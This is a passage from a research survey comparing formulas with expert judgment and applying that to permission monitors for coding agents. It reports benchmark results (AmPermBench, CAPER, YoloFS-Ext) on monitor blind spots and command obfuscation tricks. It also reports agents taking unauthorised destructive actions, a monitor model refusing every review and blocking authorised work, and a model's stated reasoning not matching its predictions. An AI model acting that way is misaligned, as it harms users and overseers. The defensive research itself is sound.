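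Thresholds don't explain every difference between experts and formulas. In a study of 1,038 patients, doctors were better than a different formula, the revised Geneva score, at telling patients with clots from those without. Both missed about the same share of clots, 10% for the doctors and 11% for the formula, but the doctors flagged only 42% of the patients without clots, while the formula flagged 67%.

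The contrast with the older reviews may partly reflect how researchers measure performance. A correlation can reward a method for ranking cases correctly, without any threshold. Dawes defended the use of correlations because many decisions are comparative. A university with 20 places, for example, can rank all its applicants and choose the best 20. But a doctor in an emergency department has to decide about each patient in turn, as a gate does with each action.

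The doctors in the medical studies may also have had advantages. Many filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual. They had usually examined the patient as well, so some comparisons did not meet Meehl's condition that both sides have the same facts. The evidence is also of poor quality. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. One common flaw was failing to hide the true diagnosis from whoever applied the rule, which would favour the rule.

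Doctors may also act differently from how they say they would. In two of three studies of ankle injuries, a set of rules for ordering X-rays flagged more patients than the doctors did. But some of those doctors knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so there was little risk in saying that one was unnecessary. In a randomised trial in France, doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they decided for themselves and 79% when they applied the rules. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues later gathered 27 randomised studies comparing diagnosis with and without such rules in *Systematic review of the effects of care* (2017), but judged most of them to be at high or uncertain risk of bias.

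## Why formulas beat experts, and whether the reasons apply to AI monitors

In most of these studies, formulas predicted at least as well as experts. Recht explains this with decision theory, while Grove and Meehl point to weaknesses in how people combine facts. Both explanations assume conditions that a gate for coding agents only partly meets.

### The best prediction is a rate

Recht adapts an argument that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. To illustrate it with invented counts, suppose a team has records of 200 force-pushes by its agents. A force-push can destroy other people's work on a branch. The records show only whether each one did harm and whether anyone else had work on the branch.

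| Who had work on the branch | Force-pushes | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Other people too | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The task is to give each force-push a probability of harm, p, before anyone knows the outcome, y, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.

1. Choose how to score a prediction. A popular choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better.
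2. Sort the cases into groups with the same recorded facts. The forecaster has nothing else to go on, so every case in a group has the same p.
3. Average the score within each group. If a share q of the group is harmful, the average is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q).
4. Choose the p that makes this average smallest. The second term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q.

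The best prediction is therefore 0.02 for a branch that only the agent has worked on and 0.60 for a shared one. Someone who predicted 0.90 for every shared branch would average 0.33 in that group instead of 0.24. Under a different score, the best prediction may not equal the group's rate, but it still depends only on that rate.

If a gate can only allow or block, and every error counts equally, the best policy is to block every push to a shared branch and allow the rest. This policy allows 3 harmful pushes and blocks 20 harmless ones, for a total of 23 errors. Suppose a reviewer also knows only whether the branch is shared, but applies that fact inconsistently, blocking 40 of the 50 pushes to shared branches and allowing the other ten. The reviewer would make 25 errors on average.

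Nobody knows future rates, so a forecaster has to estimate them from past cases. If the future resembles the past, a table of past rates will come close to the best possible score, so an expert with the same facts can do little better. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of score determines the best method.

However, the derivation supports only the right formula. The formula "Block every force-push", for example, would be wrong about 167 of the 200.

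### Why experts fall short of it

Grove and Meehl argue that an expert who weighs up a case is usually trying to do a formula's calculation in their head. People weight the facts poorly and apply those weights inconsistently. Meehl compared this to estimating a supermarket bill by looking at the groceries, which nobody does. Fifteen studies have repeated Goldberg's finding that a formula imitating an expert can predict better than the expert. Practice doesn't seem to fix this. In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges learned after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, and they still did much worse than a formula that gave four variables equal weight.

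Some experts would reply that they reason from causes instead of averaging past cases. According to Grove and Meehl, that works only with a fairly complete theory, access to the facts the theory needs, and accurate measurements of them. They thought no social science had any of the three. Software comes closer to meeting these conditions, since Git's manual describes what a force-push does and code can look up whose work is on the branch. The user's intentions remain uncertain, but a monitor reasoning about a command's effect has a better theory than a psychiatrist reasoning about a parolee's behavior. The old studies may therefore understate how well causal reasoning can work in a gate.

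In some experiments, people judged everyday problems well by using quick rules of thumb. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a page from an online notebook, contrasts these experiments with the findings that favor formulas. The comparisons with formulas may not reproduce the conditions in which clinicians normally work, which could explain the conflict, but the notebook leaves it unresolved.

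### Do gates meet the conditions?

A gate's question has few enough possible outcomes for Meehl's comparison, though "harmful" covers both a lost scratch file and a deleted production database.

The facts also have to be in a form that a machine can process. A command already is, but the user's permission is usually somewhere in a conversation. Suppose somebody read the conversations behind the 50 pushes to shared branches and recorded whether the user had asked for each push. Users had requested 20 of them, of which one was harmful, while 29 of the other 30 were harmful. A gate that used this fact would make 5 errors in the 200 cases instead of 23. The improvement comes from reading the conversation, but a formula can use the answer once somebody has recorded it. Recht points out that machines can now read more kinds of facts. In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed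 characters, whereas language models can now process health records.

Each added fact also splits the cases into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups, so 200 force-pushes would leave most of them empty. A weighted score avoids this problem by treating each fact as adding a fixed amount to the risk, whatever the other facts are. A language model can draw on its training instead, but its estimates may not match the team's own harm rates.

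A table of past rates is useful only while the future resembles the past. Recht warns that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Grove and Meehl argue that change misleads experts too, because their habits also come from past cases. A gate based on past rates has the same problem, because a new version of the agent could change the harm rate in every group at once, and an agent may also change its behavior in response to the gate.

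The hardest condition for a gate to meet is having a record of outcomes. Burgess could find out which men had broken parole, but teams that build gates mostly have opinions about actions instead. The labels in Beno's dataset, for example, record whether a written rule covers an action, not whether the action hurt anyone. A blocked action has no outcome to record. Parole research had the same gap, since Burgess's data covered only men the board had released. Meta's RADAR comes closer to the old studies because its risk model predicts production incidents, which people can count later.

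### Most of the winning formulas had learned from outcomes

The old studies can show only so much about hand-written rules, because most of the formulas that beat experts were equations fitted to past outcomes or tables of past rates. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* describes the usual procedure as asking experts which features they look at, then fitting a statistical model to those features, so that the weights come from data. A team that writes a denylist also lists what to look for, but often has no data to test the list on.

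Grove and Meehl similarly point out that a computer's printed interpretation of a psychological test is mechanical but not necessarily a statistical prediction. The same is true of a denylist that nobody has checked against outcomes. The studies therefore don't show that hand-written rules beat trained models. If anything, they favour the fitted risk score, which is a small trained model.

Equal-weight checklists offer the closest thing to support for hand-written rules. Burgess's parole tally had no fitted weights, and Grove and Meehl report that expert opinion determined which factors counted as favourable. But a checklist combines favourable and unfavourable facts, whereas a denylist blocks an action on a single match, regardless of any reassuring facts. A points system, such as the equal-weight version of the branch-deletion score, would be closer to Burgess's tally.

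Grove and Meehl also suggested that clinics with no formula of their own pool the opinions of local experts and turn the result into a formal procedure. They expected this procedure to do as well as the experts, and probably somewhat better. This is the most direct endorsement of hand-written rules in their article, but they cite no test of the prediction.

A team can also check its rules after writing them. *Reason Less, Verify More* audits four hand-written gates by their effect on completed tasks. The gate that checks whether a cancellation is allowed produced most of the improvement, while the other three covered more of the policy but added little. The audit shows which rule is useful for completing tasks, though it doesn't measure prevented harm. Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could do this kind of check by tallying hits and misses over a few hundred cases. If a team did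 this for every entry in a denylist, and narrowed the entries that mostly stopped harmless work, the list would gradually become actuarial.

### Is a language model a formula or a clinician?

A language-model monitor fits neither of Meehl's categories well. It is mechanical by his literal definition, because it runs on a computer as a long series of specified calculations. But in their meta-analysis, Grove and Meehl counted computer programs as mechanical if their predictions were precisely reproducible, and the outputs of hosted language models often are not.

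A general model used as a monitor was trained mostly to predict text and to give answers that people prefer. Nobody has fitted it to records of which agent actions caused harm. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained on policy violations is closer to an actuarial method, although its labels record broken rules rather than harm.

The monitor most resembles what Meehl called clinical judgment in how it combines facts, although he was describing people. The prompt for Claude Code's monitor instructs the model to consider what the user authorised and what the action would do, but it doesn't specify how heavily to weigh a vague request against an irreversible deletion. The model decides that case by case, and nobody can see how much weight it gave each fact.

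| Gate | How it combines the facts | Fitted to recorded harm? | Same answer to the same input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Blocks on any match | No | Yes |
| Hand-written points system | Adds up the points | No | Yes |
| Fitted risk score | Adds up weights taken from past cases | Yes | Yes |
| General model with written instructions | Informally | No | Usually |
| Model trained on labelled violations | Informally | Only if the labels record harm | Usually |

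How we classify the monitor matters less than whether it shares the weaknesses that made clinicians do worse than formulas. Researchers have measured how consistently language models judge the same case and how their judgments compare with those of simple fitted models given the same facts.

### How consistently models judge the same case

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act in risky situations, uses language models as judges. Three judges each assessed the same 243 cases three times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Even so, a judge's three verdicts did not always match. They agreed in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question. On whether an action was safe, they agreed in 94.0% to 98.8%, so the verdict changed between runs in roughly 1% to 6% of cases.

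Raising a model's temperature makes its output more random and its verdicts less stable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which models repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% at temperature one.

Overall scores vary less between runs than single verdicts do. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, ran seven open models eight times on 1,139 records of agent behaviour, at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of most scores was below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22. But a monitor's score stays the same if it catches ten new harmful actions and misses ten that it used to catch. A company that tracks only monthly totals would not notice the change, though its users might. Verdicts probably vary most on ambiguous cases, such as the vague requests on which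 Yang and colleagues found Claude Code's monitor inconsistent.

Models can also change their answers when only the presentation changes. Beno gave models general instructions, such as to judge each rule independently, either once per request or repeated with every rule. Stating them once raised recall for 11 models and lowered it for 12, with a largest gain of 6.7 percentage points and a largest loss of 11.1. Beno ran the two versions on different dates, however, so the services may also have changed. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a report that a hosted decision model changed its answers when researchers renamed the options.

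A denylist always gives the same result for the same text, but it can give different results for two commands that delete the same branch. The formulas in Meehl's studies avoided this problem because a person had already turned each case into standard facts. A gate for shell commands needs something to do the same for each command, either code that interprets it or a model that reads it.

Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. Norman and colleagues had 21 language models make about 541,000 judgments of which of two answers was better. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly consistent from one run to the next but favoured answers in a particular position. An unbiased judge shown each pair in both orders would pick each position half the time. These two deviated from that by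 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A gate usually judges one action at a time, so this bias may not affect it. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on one benchmark and twentieth on another. This is more relevant to choosing a monitor, because good performance on one kind of judgment may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

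### Language models against simple fitted models

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) came close to repeating Meehl's comparison with a language model in the clinician's place. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of past cases with their outcomes and asked it to predict the outcomes of new cases in the same table. The model had to answer directly, without tools or code. They also ran eight standard statistical methods on the same data.

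The researchers began with 19 datasets and kept 11 for the main analysis, partly because Claude had memorised some of the others. On a scale where 0 is the score for always guessing the most common outcome and 1 is the score of the best standard method, Claude scored about 0.42. When the researchers mixed each dataset's facts into a larger or smaller number of columns, the standard methods held steady or improved as columns were added, but Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common outcome. It could still find and copy a column containing the answer among as many as 60 others, so it could read the facts but not combine them. The doctors in Einhorn's biopsy study had the same problem.

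The results apply only loosely to a monitor. Claude's general knowledge could not help it with meaningless columns of mixed-up numbers, whereas a monitor can use what it knows about git and about people's requests. Claude Opus 4.6 also dates from February 2026, and a model with tools could have written a short program to fit the data. The experiment is better evidence against pasting a team's log of past actions into the monitor's prompt and asking for a probability of harm, because ordinary code would count the cases more reliably.

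Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude to explain the rule behind its predictions on 20 simple two-column datasets. In 14 of them, the stated rule did not match the data, though in four of those 14 the predictions were largely right. A monitor's written reason for allowing an action may be just as poor a guide to how it decided, so anyone who audits a gate by reading its explanations could be misled.

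Medical prediction, where many of the older comparisons took place, gives a similar result. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks. Traditional fitted models did better throughout, except that Gemini 2 Flash beat them on one of three performance measures in one task. Those language models are now old. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (Efraimidis, 2025) included GPT-5 and used small tables. The language models were poor at predicting continuous quantities, such as a price, but did better at sorting cases into classes, which is what a gate does.

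There is also some evidence on decision models, which are fast and return a probability for each question. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Beno cites Rafe and Das (2026), who found that trained classifiers can do better when a team has labelled data for the task. *Train After You Measure* (2026) cites a study of network traffic in which conventional classifiers trained on a few thousand records outperformed Jev. It also cites research on decision models inside agent loops, where most wrong decisions came after the model had read the situation correctly.

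If that last result holds for gates, it supports using a model to establish the facts and code to combine them. But none of these studies tested a gate on real coding-agent actions with known consequences. A direct test would apply Goldberg's and Einhorn's method to a monitor. Researchers would have a language model rate each action on a few questions, fit a simple formula that predicts the recorded harm from those ratings, and compare the formula's predictions with the model's own verdicts on new actions.

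### The broken leg

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and the researcher then learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. No sensible person would keep to the 84%, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare. Grove and Meehl concede that rare facts can't be dismissed for being rare, because there are many kinds and together they may affect a sizable share of cases.

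Gates face such cases too. The fitted score from the branch-deletion example gives a low risk when the user has named the branch. But an hour earlier, the user might have written, "Priya is demoing from fix/cart-total until Friday". The score doesn't account for demos, so the remark wouldn't change it. A monitor that reads the conversation could use the remark to stop the deletion.

Meehl replied that claimed exceptions must themselves be scored. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect which does better. If a monitor and a risk score disagree on 50 of 1,000 actions, the monitor gets ten more right than the score if it is right about 30 of those, and ten fewer if it is right about only 20.

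Grove and Meehl also argue that if experts' exceptions were usually right, the experts would have beaten the formulas overall, which they did not. They acknowledge that many disagreements arise because the expert weighted the usual facts badly, without claiming any exception, and that these errors could hide a smaller number of exceptions that were worth making. They knew of no study that had separated the two. They advised overruling the formula only occasionally, on very clear evidence. Experts may find that hard. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* reports that formulas outperform even experts who have seen the statistical result, apparently because the experts trust their own judgment too much.

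The broken leg example is convincing because it is nearly certain that the leg is broken and that a person in a hip cast will stay at home. Some exceptions in software are as clear. For example, code can establish that a folder contains unsaved work and that a certain command will erase it. Whether a user has consented to an action is rarely as clear. When Anthropic's monitor interpreted "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, it treated a doubtful interpretation as a fact that outweighed an obvious danger.

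A team could log every case where its monitor departs from a simple score, and later check which was right. It could then add recurring exceptions to the score as new facts, which is what Grove and Meehl recommend for formulas in general. The team would still need the monitor for exceptions nobody had foreseen.

### When one miss outweighs all the other errors

Probabilities matter even in a single case. Critics of formulas often say that an average means nothing to an individual, and Grove and Meehl answer them with a forced game of Russian roulette, in which one revolver has one bullet and the other has five. Anyone who wants to live picks the first, even though they will play only once. But accuracy is a different measure from probability, because it counts every error the same.

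Suppose one gate wrongly stops ten harmless actions out of 1,000 and stops every harmful one, so it is 99.0% accurate. A second gate makes two errors on the same actions, so it is 99.8% accurate, but one of those errors lets an agent delete the production database. If a false alarm wastes a minute and losing the database wastes a week, the less accurate gate is far better. Most of the evidence on experts and formulas consists of hit rates and correlations, which don't account for how much damage each error does.

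Recht's derivation can account for some errors being worse than others, since it works with any score that people choose in advance. But the rate of a rare error is hard to estimate. If one action in 100,000 of some kind destroys a database, a log of 10,000 such actions has about a 90% chance of containing no example, in which case a table built from it would put the risk at zero. The average is also more meaningful to a company that sells a coding agent, which can average over millions of actions, than to PocketOS, which had one production database to lose.

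A hand-written ban can be justified without Meehl's studies. A rule that no agent may delete the production database might predict harm poorly, because some of the deletions it blocks would be legitimate. But if legitimate deletions are rare and a person can do them by hand, a team can still prefer the rule without first estimating how often disasters would happen.

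## How many harmful actions each kind of gate can recognise

A ban on deleting the production database works only if the gate recognises a proposed deletion. The agent might delete the database with a direct command, a script or an edit to a file, and a gate that catches the command may never examine the file edit. A coverage gap is a class of harmful actions that a gate never examines or cannot recognise. Fixed rules and learned monitors both have coverage gaps, often different ones.

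### What a monitor can enforce by watching steps

In 2000 the computer scientist Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy therefore has to meet three conditions:

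1. It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows every action. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state, where it halts the program at any attempt to send.

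A ban on leaking a password fails the first condition. A message leaks the password if the program would have sent something else had the password been different, and a monitor can't tell this from a single run. It can enforce a stricter ban on sending anything after reading the password file, but that will also stop harmless messages. A requirement that an agent eventually release a shared test server fails the third condition, because the agent could always comply later. Adding a deadline makes the requirement enforceable.

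These limits apply to learned monitors as well as fixed rules if both decide from the same steps. "Never delete a shared branch without the user's consent" is a safety property because the harm happens at one identifiable step. But Schneider also assumes that a computer can always carry out the test required at each step, such as checking whether the step sends a message. Nobody has an exact test for consent, so a learned monitor estimates whether the user has given it.

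The size of the step a gate checks matters too. When an agent runs `make clean`, the operating system handles thousands of small steps, and a sandbox can stop the one that deletes a protected file. A gate on tool calls handles the whole command as one step and has to predict from text what it will do.

### Why a program's text is not always enough

No procedure can do that correctly for every program. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether running it will delete the file `notes.txt`. A programmer could then write a program that does the following:

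1. Run the checker on this program's own text.
2. If the answer is "it deletes the file", stop.
3. If the answer is "it does not", delete the file.

The checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, so it can't exist. This is a variant of Alan Turing's 1936 argument that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The argument applies whether the checker is a regular expression, a language model or a person.

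The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A gate can still judge most scripts correctly and block the ones it can't analyse. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's monitor by default blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable names, if the conversation doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can try again with the folder's actual name. A separate fixed check looks for deletions of critical folders, such as the user's home folder, including deletions inside nested commands and short inline scripts. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands.

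### How much of a written policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues asked how many safety and security requirements ordinary code could enforce. They began with 80 benchmarks for testing agents, most of which had no requirements they could count. Forty-nine stated no requirements, and another 19 stated only goals with the important terms undefined, such as an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe". Seven had requirements precise enough to check an agent's actions against, and five were unclear.

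The researchers analysed two of the seven, τ²-bench and CAR-bench (a test of voice assistants in cars), and treated each policy sentence as a candidate requirement. To add a third field, they used language models to write a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records and has no policy of its own. They then removed sentences that only stated facts or that no agent could satisfy by its behaviour.

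| Benchmark | Requirements counted | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed code that tracks the order of events or the movement of information.

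The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some banned made-up information, and others prescribed the order of a conversation. The rest called for common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This last group is closest to the problem of checking, at a gate, whether a user has consented to an action. Hong and colleagues suggest that a team could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but the rule would exclude a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

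The 74% is a share of sentences in policies, so it doesn't measure the share of harmful actions that code could stop. One unenforceable sentence might cover most of the harm. The figure also depends on who wrote the policy. Code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the two existing policies and 60% of those in the generated one.

None of the three benchmarks tests coding agents. Hong and colleagues class Claude Code as a general-purpose agent, and none of the 55 benchmarks for such agents stated precise rules that applied across tasks. An airline agent has a short list of tools, so someone can specify in advance what each tool may do. The closest figure for coding agents comes from Yan, who found that 4–16% of security rules had a matching built-in control. That figure excludes checks that a team could program itself.

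### Auto mode on ambiguous tasks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) counted actions instead of policy sentences. They created AmPermBench, the 128 tasks that Yang and colleagues later reused, and used it in spring 2026 to test Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The tasks involve deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files.

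The researchers varied how directly the user asks, how many targets the wording could match, and whether the target is a test or production system. For example, a direct request is "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", and a vague one is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Claude Opus compared each action with the benchmark's answer key. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44.

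The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the monitor examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 edits that skipped the monitor | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The last row results from auto mode's fixed rule exempting edits inside the project from review. In this test, the project folders contained files such as `jobs.json` and `objects.json`, which recorded the live state of the system. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it edited the record directly because that tool was available, not to evade the monitor. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the file-removal tasks.

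The fixed rule and the learned monitor each let unauthorised actions through. Even with a perfect monitor, auto mode would have missed 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions (36%), because the rule exempted edits from monitoring. If the monitor had also checked those edits, and caught them as often as it caught other unauthorised actions, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%.

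Auto mode seems to have responded more to signs of danger than to what the user had authorised. On production systems it missed 74.7% of unauthorised actions, compared with 88.1% on test systems, but it also stopped more of the authorised ones (34.8% compared with 9.2%). The net benefit was small, as the agent finished 32.8% of tasks without touching anything unauthorised, compared with 29.7% with no gate.

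Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with the 17% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic's actions came from real sessions, while AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The test also probably exaggerates the gap for edits, because it replaced the real commands with stand-ins that the agent often failed to find. But some real projects do control live systems through settings files.

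The exemption has since narrowed. As of late November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, agents can still edit files in the working folder without review, except for a list of protected paths. These include the `.git` folder, the files that run when a shell starts, and Claude Code's own settings. Edits to them go to the monitor even if a user's rule allows them. A file like `jobs.json` is not on the list, so the edits that AmPermBench exposed would still skip the monitor. A team that knows about such a file can write a deny rule for it.

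Yang and colleagues reran the tasks on a later version and counted only actions that reached the monitor. Their 54% miss rate for Claude Code should therefore be compared with the earlier 70.3%. The 54% figure is based on only 24 unauthorised actions.

They also found that a gate can block more harmful actions without recognising more of them. When they replaced Claude Code's monitor with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of harmful actions missed fell from 10 of the 24 to one. But the new model refused every one of the 197 requests for a second-stage review, and Claude Code blocks an action when the monitor refuses to answer. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

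### Running a command before judging it

Fixed rules that match text can do well when the danger is in the command itself. *AgentTrust* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) combines 170 such rules with code that undoes common disguises, such as `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which hides the name of the deletion command in a variable. Its verdicts matched the labels in 95.0% of the 300 scenarios in its own benchmark. They also matched in 96.7% of another 630, but only after changes to the rules, so the second figure doesn't show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar commands.

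Decoding a command does not help when the danger is in another file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build artifacts, the files a project generates when it compiles, and then compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program looks up what "clean" means in the project's Makefile. The same request and command could delete only the `build/` folder in one project, which the next command will recreate, but delete the source code and the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, in another.

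Their gate, CAPER, runs each shell command before deciding on it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the isolated container that holds the project.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records every request the command makes to the operating system, and holds back the output.
3. Ordinary code condenses this record into a short report of the consequences, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of password files. For small text files, the report includes what changed.
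4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, the container keeps the results, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one recorded case, an agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script read `.env`, a file that usually holds passwords and access keys, and then tried to connect to outside addresses. Nothing in the command indicated that the script would do this, but CAPER blocked it.

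Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. They used 682 tasks from SABER, in which an ordinary request can end in harm because of planted instructions, an agent's mistake, or something in the project that makes the request dangerous. They built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from an earlier set of tasks. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless version with the same request and command.

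They compared CAPER with CARE, a rule-based checker that sends unclear cases to a language model, and with three guardrail models, which are trained to spot unsafe content or actions. They also ran auto mode with Anthropic's own rules and prompt, but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, the same model that made CAPER's decisions. The auto mode figures are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The agent in every row below was GLM-5.3-Flash.

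| Gate | SABER: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmful command blocked | Harmless twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE (rules first) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (guardrail model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (guardrail model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guardrail model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
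| Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On YoloFS-Ext, every gate that judged only text blocked harmful commands about as often as their harmless counterparts. This was true whether the gate relied mainly on rules or on a trained model. With TS-Guard, more tasks ended in harm than with no gate. It blocked 39% of the commands it checked but few of the harmful ones, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before using them.

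On SABER, CAPER's advantage over auto mode depended on the type of harm. Code-tampering tasks ended in harm 2.6% of the time with CAPER and 17.5% with auto mode. For data destruction, the rates were 14.3% and 13.0%, so CAPER had no advantage. CARE was slightly better than CAPER at preventing file-system damage, presumably because a trial run adds little when the command already specifies what it will delete.

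CAPER was also stricter on SABER, blocking at least one command in 79% of tasks, compared with 49% for auto mode. The agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER and 57.4% with no gate. The 1.0% false-alarm rate comes only from YoloFS-Ext, which Wu and colleagues designed to test harm hidden in tools. They also corrected SABER's scoring, but CAPER still did best under the original scoring, with 9.0% of tasks ending in harm compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

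The trial run adds a median of about half a second to each allowed command, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision.

### Evidence or judgment?

Wu and colleagues then kept the same model and changed only what it received. These results are from YoloFS-Ext.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
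| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Giving the model more of the conversation made it block more often, which reduced harm but also stopped more harmless tools. Predicted effects had the same drawback. When the tool was a compiled program that the predicting model couldn't read, the gate blocked every harmless twin. Only observed effects reduced both kinds of error.

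Yang and colleagues' tests on AmPermBench support the same conclusion. Stating the scope reduced the share of out-of-scope actions that monitors approved from 58% to 9%, averaged over ten model settings. Adding tool outputs and the current owner and status of each target reduced it to 1%. Without a stated scope, even the best of the ten settings missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorised ones.

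What a gate observes may therefore matter more than whether it is learned. In Ravindran and Deochake's small test, logic rules, Python code and a language model did equally well once they had the results of trial runs. But the quality of the judge also matters. When Wu and colleagues gave the observed effects to a weaker model, it blocked far fewer harmless twins (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but more dangerous tasks ended in harm (33.3% instead of 25.5%).

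The effect of the evidence also depends on who receives it and when. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets it undo them. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. But undoing a command can't retrieve a password that has already been sent off the machine, and on SABER slightly more tasks ended in harm with YoloFS than with no gate.

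### What fixed rules could do with observed effects

In CAPER, a language model makes the final decision, and Wu and colleagues did not test fixed rules on the same reports. There is reason to think such rules would do well on some kinds of harm.

YoloFS-Ext's scoring uses a fixed rule of this sort. Ordinary code inspects the final files and records harm if a particular protected file is missing or has lost its original content. A gate wouldn't have that file's name in advance, but it could block any command that removes content from an existing file outside the build folder. This rule would probably separate most of the benchmark's dangerous tools from their harmless counterparts, but it would cause constant interruptions in real projects, where agents rewrite existing files all the time. A narrower rule could block only commands that destroy content not saved in any commit or backup. It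 would block the Makefile that deletes the only copy of the project's history and allow routine rewrites of saved files.

Schneider's ban on sending after reading also becomes practical once the gate has a record of what a program did. A rule could block any program that reads `.env` and then tries to contact an address not on an allowlist. This rule would have stopped the dependency script. The allowlist is necessary because many programs legitimately read an access key and send it to the service that issued it.

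In the branch-deletion example, a denylist entry for `--delete` misses the version of the command that uses a colon. A dry run of a Git push contacts the server and lists what would change without changing it. It lists the same deletion for both commands, so one rule on that output covers both. CAPER's trial run would be less useful here because its network is off, and the report would show only an attempt to connect.

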